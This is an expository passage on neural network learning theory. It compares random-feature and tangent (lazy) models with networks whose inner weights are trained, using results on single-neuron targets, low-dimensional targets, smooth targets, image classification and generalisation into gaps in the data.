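The diagonal network's formula also applies to a ReLU network in which training changes each neuron's outer weight a_i and the length |w_i| of its inner weights, but not their direction or the neuron's threshold. If the neurons start in twin pairs with |a_i| = |w_i|, the net outer weight of each pair follows the same equations as β_j.

For the three-dimensional peak with thresholds uniform on [−1, 1] and very many neurons, the one-input function g from which the peak is built satisfies

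g″(s) = (S/2) sinh(A + Bs + Cs²) for 0 ≤ s ≤ 1

Here S is the value of Σ |a_i||w_i| at the start, and the data conditions on g determine A, B and C. If S is large, the sinh is nearly equal to its argument. Then g″ is a quadratic, which is the random feature solution. If S is small, the sinh is large only where the quadratic is at its extremes, so the bending gathers at s = 0, 1/2 and 1, where the minimum-norm solution of the trained network has its bends. Solving for A, B and C numerically gives the profiles in between:

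| S | Xavier gain with about this S | Second derivative at the tip | f(0.1) | f(0.25) | f(0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | very large | −12 | 0.948 | 0.738 | 0.313 |
| 12.6 | 2.2 | −21 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | −42 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| towards 0 | towards 0 | infinite | 0.85 | 0.625 | 0.25 |

The tip is rounded at every gain above zero and sharpens slowly as the gain shrinks, with a tenfold change in S moving f(0.1) by only about 0.03. The tip becomes a point as the gain goes to zero, and the thresholds don't have to move for this to happen, because neurons with thresholds near zero grow more than the others.

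At Park and colleagues' standard gain of √2, S is about 5 and this restricted network would have f(0.1) of roughly 0.92, while the function that matched their three-dimensional run has f(0.1) = 0.86. Growth alone therefore seems too slow to produce the pointed peak they observed. The rest of the sharpening probably came from the neurons turning, which the restricted network does not allow.

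## When the difference matters for prediction

Prediction is usually measured by test error, the average squared error on new inputs from the same distribution as the training data. Training the inner weights helps most when the target depends on a few directions in a high-dimensional input, because the weights can align with those directions. Random feature models, whose inner weights are fixed, can do better when the target is smooth.

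### A single neuron is hard for frozen features

Suppose the target is a linear function w\*·x with |w\*| = 1, the inputs are standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and the model combines m linear features w_i·x with random directions w_i. The model can only represent w·x when w is a combination of the w_i. On average, the span of the w_i captures a fraction m/d of the squared length of w\*, so the smallest possible squared error is about 1 − m/d. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proves that with d/2 features or fewer, the squared error is at least 1/4, except with exponentially small probability.

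For a linear target, d random features are enough. For a single ReLU neuron the price can be exponential in d. The setting of the main theorem is as follows:

- The inputs are standard Gaussian in d dimensions.
- The target is σ(w\*·x + b\*), with |w\*| = d³.
- The model is Σ a_i f_i(x), with m features. Each f_i is a fixed function of random projections of x, and only the a_i are trainable.

The features can be random ReLU neurons, but they can also be neurons in a deep random network, as long as their typical size is not exponentially large in d. The theorem says that there is a bias b\*, at most 6d⁴ + 1 in size, such that for every w\* of length d³ a squared error of 1/50 or less requires

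m · max|a_i| ≥ exp(cd)/(200d⁴)

for a constant c > 0 that does not depend on d. Either the number of features or the largest outer weight must therefore be exponential in d. Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that large weights do not help and that the number of features alone must be exponential.

The proof uses a triangular wave ψ, which zigzags between −1 and 1 and turns every 2 units. About 6d² ReLU neurons that share one direction w, with different biases and outer weights of size at most 2, add up to ψ(w·x). If |w| = d, then w·x has a standard deviation of d, so the wave turns many times over the range where most inputs lie. A small change in the direction of w puts the new wave out of step with the old one, so waves along different directions are almost uncorrelated. One fixed function therefore cannot correlate noticeably with many of them. If the function has unit norm, its squared correlation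 with the wave along a random direction w is at most 20 exp(−cd) on average.

A random feature model fixes its features before it receives any labels, so they are almost uncorrelated with a typical wave, as is any combination of them with moderate weights. Such a combination cannot approximate the wave, whose mean square is at least 1/6. The wave is a sum of neurons, and if the features could approximate each neuron well enough, they could also approximate the sum. They must therefore fail to approximate at least one of the neurons. Because the random projections have no preferred direction, if the features fail for a neuron with one w, they also fail for every w of the same length. Multiplying w and b by d² then turns the permitted error, which shrinks with d, into a constant.

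A second theorem does not assume random projections and covers any features that do not depend on the target, including those of kernel methods and the tangent model. It guarantees only that some neuron is hard to approximate with such features, whereas the first theorem applies to every direction. By contrast, gradient descent on one ReLU neuron learns such a target from roughly d log d examples.

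The exponential requirement applies to very accurate fits. A neuron with |w\*| = d³ and b\* = 0 has a mean square of d⁶/2, so for d = 10 an error of 1/50 is one part in 25 million. A rough approximation is much easier. Yehudai and Shamir also prove that wide networks trained by stochastic gradient descent do at least about as well as their own random features, and can therefore compete with any polynomial of fixed degree and bounded coefficients. The guarantee is far from practical because the required width grows like (12d)^(12k²) for degree k.

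### Targets that depend on a few directions

Ghorbani and colleagues worked out a case in 2019 in which both frozen models fail at moderate width. The target is a quadratic function x·Bx plus a constant, the inputs are Gaussian, the data are unlimited, and the number of neurons m grows in proportion to d. The errors of the frozen models depend on the target only through

t = (trace of B)² / (d · sum of the squared entries of B)

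which is 1 if the function curves equally in all directions and 1/d if it depends on one direction only. As a fraction of the target's variance, the errors are

Random features, many neurons per input: 1 − t

Tangent model, inner weights only, m < d: (1 − m/d)²(1 − t) + (1 − m/d)t

The random feature formula holds when the inner weights are equally likely to point in any direction, and the tangent formula assumes neurons that square their input.

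When d = 450, the size used in the simulations, and the target depends on a single direction, the random feature model leaves 99.8% of the error, even with many neurons per input dimension. The tangent model with 225 neurons leaves 25%. A fully trained network of m squaring neurons fits the m most important directions of B, so it needs only one neuron for this target. The tangent model also reaches zero error on quadratic targets once m ≥ d, so its disadvantage there exists only when the network is narrower than the input.

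The random feature model fails because its neurons are spread over all d² or so possible quadratic terms, of which the target uses one. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues generalize this count in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* If the inputs are spread equally in all directions and the sample size n lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), kernel regression learns only the part of the target that a polynomial of degree ℓ can express. With unlimited data, the same rule holds for m random features, with m in place of n.

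For one ReLU neuron σ(w·x) with |w| = 1, the rule shows why moderate accuracy is easy to reach but high accuracy is not. The shares below come from expanding σ in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal for Gaussian inputs.

| Degree learned | Examples or random features needed | For d = 100 | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about d | 100 | 27% |
| 2 | about d² | 10 thousand | 3.3% |
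| 4 | about d⁴ | 100 million | 1.4% |
| 6 | about d⁶ | 1 trillion | 0.8% |

The theorems assume smooth kernels and activations, so these numbers are only a rough guide to the ReLU model. They suggest that a random feature model would explain 97% of the variance with a practical number of neurons and then almost stop improving.

Real inputs are rarely spread equally in all directions. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore consider inputs whose variance is r² times larger in d0 "signal" directions, the only ones on which the target depends. Kernel methods then behave as if the input had

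d_eff = max(d0, d/r²)

dimensions. With d = 1,024 and d0 = 16, the effective dimension is 1,024 if all directions have equal variance, 128 if r² = 8 and 16 if r² = 64. Learning a quadratic target then takes on the order of a million, 16,000 and 256 examples. At the last value, kernel regression does as well as if someone had told it which 16 directions matter. The width at which a neural network can represent the target depends on d0 alone, although this part of the theory does not prove that training finds the representation.

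Ghorbani and colleagues tested this idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. On the original images, a two-layer network with 4,096 neurons, its tangent model, a random feature model with 321,126 neurons and the matching kernels had similar accuracy. The researchers then added noise to the fine detail of both training and test images, which spreads the inputs over more directions without changing what determines the class. As the noise grew, the accuracy of every fixed-feature method fell quickly, while the trained network's fell much less. This is good evidence that the alignment between inputs and target decides when fixed features suffice, because nothing else changed.

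### One gradient step

The inner weights need not move for long to gain an advantage. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, analyse a network in which

1. the outer weights stay fixed while the inner weights take one gradient step, and
2. ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on squared weights) then fits the outer weights on fresh data.

Random features, the tangent model and a large class of kernels have too few examples to do better than the best linear function of the input when the inputs are Gaussian, the target depends on only one direction, σ\*(β·x), and the numbers of examples, input dimensions and neurons grow in proportion.

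In the first gradient step, every neuron moves approximately along the same vector, the average of the inputs weighted by their labels, by an amount proportional to its outer weight a_i. For Gaussian inputs, this average points in the direction β, apart from noise, so the step gives every neuron a component along the only direction that matters for prediction.

The size of the step determines how much this helps. With a step size η that stays fixed as the network grows, each neuron of length 1 moves by only about 1/√m. The error falls below that of the original random features, but Ba and colleagues prove that it cannot fall below that of the best linear function. With η proportional to √m, each neuron moves by an amount comparable to its length. For some targets, the same regression then has lower error than both the best linear function and the fixed kernels, with the same order of data.

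The setting is idealised in two ways. It uses a second batch of data for the regression, which makes the analysis possible because the learned features are independent of that batch. It also requires the target to have a linear part, because otherwise the label-weighted average of the inputs gives no information about β. One step of this kind would not learn β from a target such as (β·x)² − 1.

### Features arrive one at a time

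A target can depend on many directions of unequal importance. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) ask how many of these directions any method could learn from n noisy examples. The labels come from a teacher network with k neurons, where k is proportional to the input dimension d and the i-th neuron has an outer weight proportional to i^(−β). They use as a benchmark the best possible prediction given everything about the teacher except its inner weights.

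A teacher neuron with outer weight v_i is learnable if

(n/d) · v_i² / (noise variance + current error)

exceeds a threshold that depends only on the activation function. Below the threshold, even the best possible method learns nothing about that neuron's direction. As n grows, the neurons cross the threshold one after another, and the overlap between the estimated and the true direction jumps from zero to a clearly positive value each time.

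If β is above 1/2, the number of learnable neurons k_c grows like (n/d)^(1/(2β)) until it reaches k, and the error is of order k_c·d/n throughout. With β = 1, four times as much data doubles the number of learnable neurons and halves the error. All k neurons are learnable once n is of order k^(2β)·d, and from then on the error falls like 1/n. For β = 1, k = 100 and d = 200, that takes around 2 million examples, up to a constant factor.

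Nguyen and Barbier also trained students with Adam on a teacher of this size with β = 1, averaging over 9 runs. With 40,000 examples, a student narrower than the teacher had a lower test error than one as wide as the teacher, because the wider student's extra neurons fit directions that were not yet learnable. Students with about k_c neurons followed the predicted rates, up to a small gap.

The derivation is heuristic, though simulations agree with it closely. It requires the activation's second Hermite coefficient to be zero, which excludes the ReLU. There is no comparison with lazy networks. The result still implies a limit on what moving the inner weights can achieve, since feature learning cannot find a direction that the available data are insufficient to identify.

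### Smooth targets favour fixed features

*Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues, 2022) studies targets that lazy models predict better than feature-learning models do. The inputs lie on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and the target is a random function with adjustable smoothness that varies in every direction. The networks have no biases. The feature-learning model is the interpolant with the lowest weight-decay penalty, and the lazy models are the minimum-norm interpolants of the tangent model and of the random feature model.

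The test error falls like n^(−β), where β is now the learning rate exponent, not the teacher's exponent above. If s measures the target's smoothness, in the sense that its values at two points a small distance h apart typically differ by h^s, continued beyond s = 1 by counting derivatives, then

Lazy: β = min(2(d − 1) + 4ν, 2s)/(d − 1), with ν = 1/2 for the tangent model and 3/2 for random features

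Trained: β = min((d − 1) + 3, 2s)/(d − 1)

For a rough target, 2s is the smallest number in all three cases and the models learn at the same rate. For a very smooth target, the model's own smoothness sets the rate:

| Input dimension d | Random features | Tangent model | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |

In five dimensions, ten times as much data would divide the error by about 3,200 for random features, 320 for the tangent model and 56 for the trained network. (For random features on the circle, the paper's text gives an exponent of 6, but its formula gives 8. That is also the rate at which a cubic spline approaches a smooth function.)

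The differences come from the bends in each interpolant. The trained network's interpolant needs at most about n neurons, so it has at most about n sharp bends, and between them it cannot match the target's curvature. On the circle, it is a chain of nearly parabolic arcs, while the random feature interpolant is close to a cubic spline, as it is on a line. The tangent model's interpolant has a corner at each data point, which is why it predicts only about as well as the trained network on the circle. In higher dimensions, the tangent model's corners are still single points, but each bend of the trained network runs along a whole hyperplane, so a neuron that helps to fit one data point also bends the function in distant parts of the sphere.

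The simplest test used the constant target f = 1. A network with an output constant b0 would fit it with no neurons, but without b0 the exact solution needs neurons spread evenly over all directions. The example therefore represents any target that does not change under some continuous transformation of the input. Petrini and colleagues fitted it in 2, 3 and 5 dimensions, averaging over 10 repetitions. The measured exponents of the tangent model and the trained network agreed with the formulas, except for the trained network in 2 dimensions with many examples, where training was too slow to reach the predicted error.

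Training from very small weights without a penalty did not find the minimum-norm solution, but it also ended with a number of distinct neurons proportional to n and gave the same rates. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on explicit weight decay. The argument is only partly a proof, because in more than two dimensions it assumes that each model reproduces the target's coarse structure exactly and that its fine structure is essentially random.

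### Image classification

Images contain both kinds of structure. Some pixels, such as those in the corners, hardly matter, which should favour feature learning. A slight shift or smooth distortion changes many pixels but not the class, which should favour a smooth function. For fully connected networks, which treat the image as a plain list of numbers, the second effect seems to be stronger. Petrini and colleagues found that lazy models using the exact tangent kernel had lower test error than feature-learning networks with 1,000 neurons per layer, averaged over random starts, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, on Fashion-MNIST and on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

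They also measured how much the predictions change when a smooth distortion moves each pixel by about one position, relative to the change under random noise of the same size. By this measure, the lazy models were less sensitive to distortions on all three data sets. The trained networks had the advantage of being less sensitive to noise in the border pixels of Fashion-MNIST images. These measurements fit the explanation, but they are correlations and don't rule out other causes.

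The order is reversed for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. In 2019, Chizat and colleagues compared standard architectures on CIFAR-10, widened to 7 or 8 times their usual number of channels. They linearised the networks with an output scale of 10⁷ and checked that every neuron stayed active for the same inputs throughout training.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
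|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-18, trained normally | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide VGG-11, trained normally | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Published random feature method | not given | 84.2% |
| Fixed features designed by hand | not given | 82.3% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The training accuracies show that these linearised networks did not fit their training data, although they had more than enough parameters to do so. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, which makes gradient descent reduce some parts of the error extremely slowly. Much of the 28-point gap between the two versions of VGG-11 could therefore come from incomplete training rather than from limits on what a linearised model can represent.

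A linearised convolutional network that Arora and colleagues designed to avoid this problem reached 77.4% without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images). That is 16 points above the linearised VGG-11, but 12 points below the normally trained VGG-11 and below the random feature method. In 2020, Ghorbani and colleagues cited several studies in which suitable kernels came close to neural networks, and at least two that found a larger gap for convolutional networks. The 2019 table therefore shows how ordinary architectures behave when linearised, but it is a poor estimate of the best performance fixed features can reach.

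### Test error and gaps in the data

The results so far concern test inputs that resemble the training inputs, not a function's behaviour in regions without data. In the three-dimensional peak problem, for example, one minimum-norm solution has a pointed peak and the other a rounded one, but both are exact wherever the data distribution puts any weight. Both would therefore have zero error on a test set from that distribution.

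More data of the same kind shrinks the gaps between neighbouring examples, but how quickly depends on the dimension. For n examples on a sphere in d dimensions, the typical distance between neighbours is proportional to n^(−1/(d − 1)), so ten times as much data shrinks it by 44% in 5 dimensions and by only 2% in 100. In low dimensions, the models' predictions on new inputs therefore converge, at a rate that depends on smoothness. In high dimensions, nearly every new input lies in a gap, and a model must learn which differences between inputs don't matter. Collecting examples elsewhere does not fill a region that has no data.

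Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, tested such a region. Each input is a point on a torus, given by two angles θ1 and θ2. The network receives cos θ1, sin θ1, cos θ2 and sin θ2. The label is 1 if exactly one of the two angles lies between 0 and π, and 0 otherwise. They removed a square patch of the torus from the training data and trained tanh networks of width 100 from small or large initial weights.

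Only the networks that started with small weights predicted the labels in the missing patch correctly. The label depends only on the signs of the two sines, and in these networks the weights on the cosines shrank to almost zero. The angles θ and π − θ have the same sine, so a network that ignores the cosines gives both the same output, and training on one is enough to predict the other. The networks that started with large weights kept nearly random input weights, which mix sines and cosines, so what they learned from the mirror image of the missing patch did not carry over to the patch.

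The same pattern appeared when the label was 1 only if both angles lay between 0 and π. The two kinds of network were equally robust to noise in the angles, which keeps the input on the torus. Networks with small initial weights were more robust to noise that pushes the input off the torus, and their advantage grew when Brandon and colleagues embedded the torus in a space with more dimensions. This agrees with the Fashion-MNIST experiment, where noise in directions that don't affect the label hurt fixed features most.

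The experiment shows that two networks that both fit the training data can predict differently in a gap because they were trained in different regimes. This evidence is narrow, because Brandon and colleagues show the learned functions as maps without giving accuracies for the patch, and because the target has a symmetry that feature learning can exploit. For a smooth target without such structure, the feature-learning solution could be less accurate in a gap than the lazy one. In the peak problem, a target with a rounded top would favour the random feature model, and one with a conical tip would favour the trained network.
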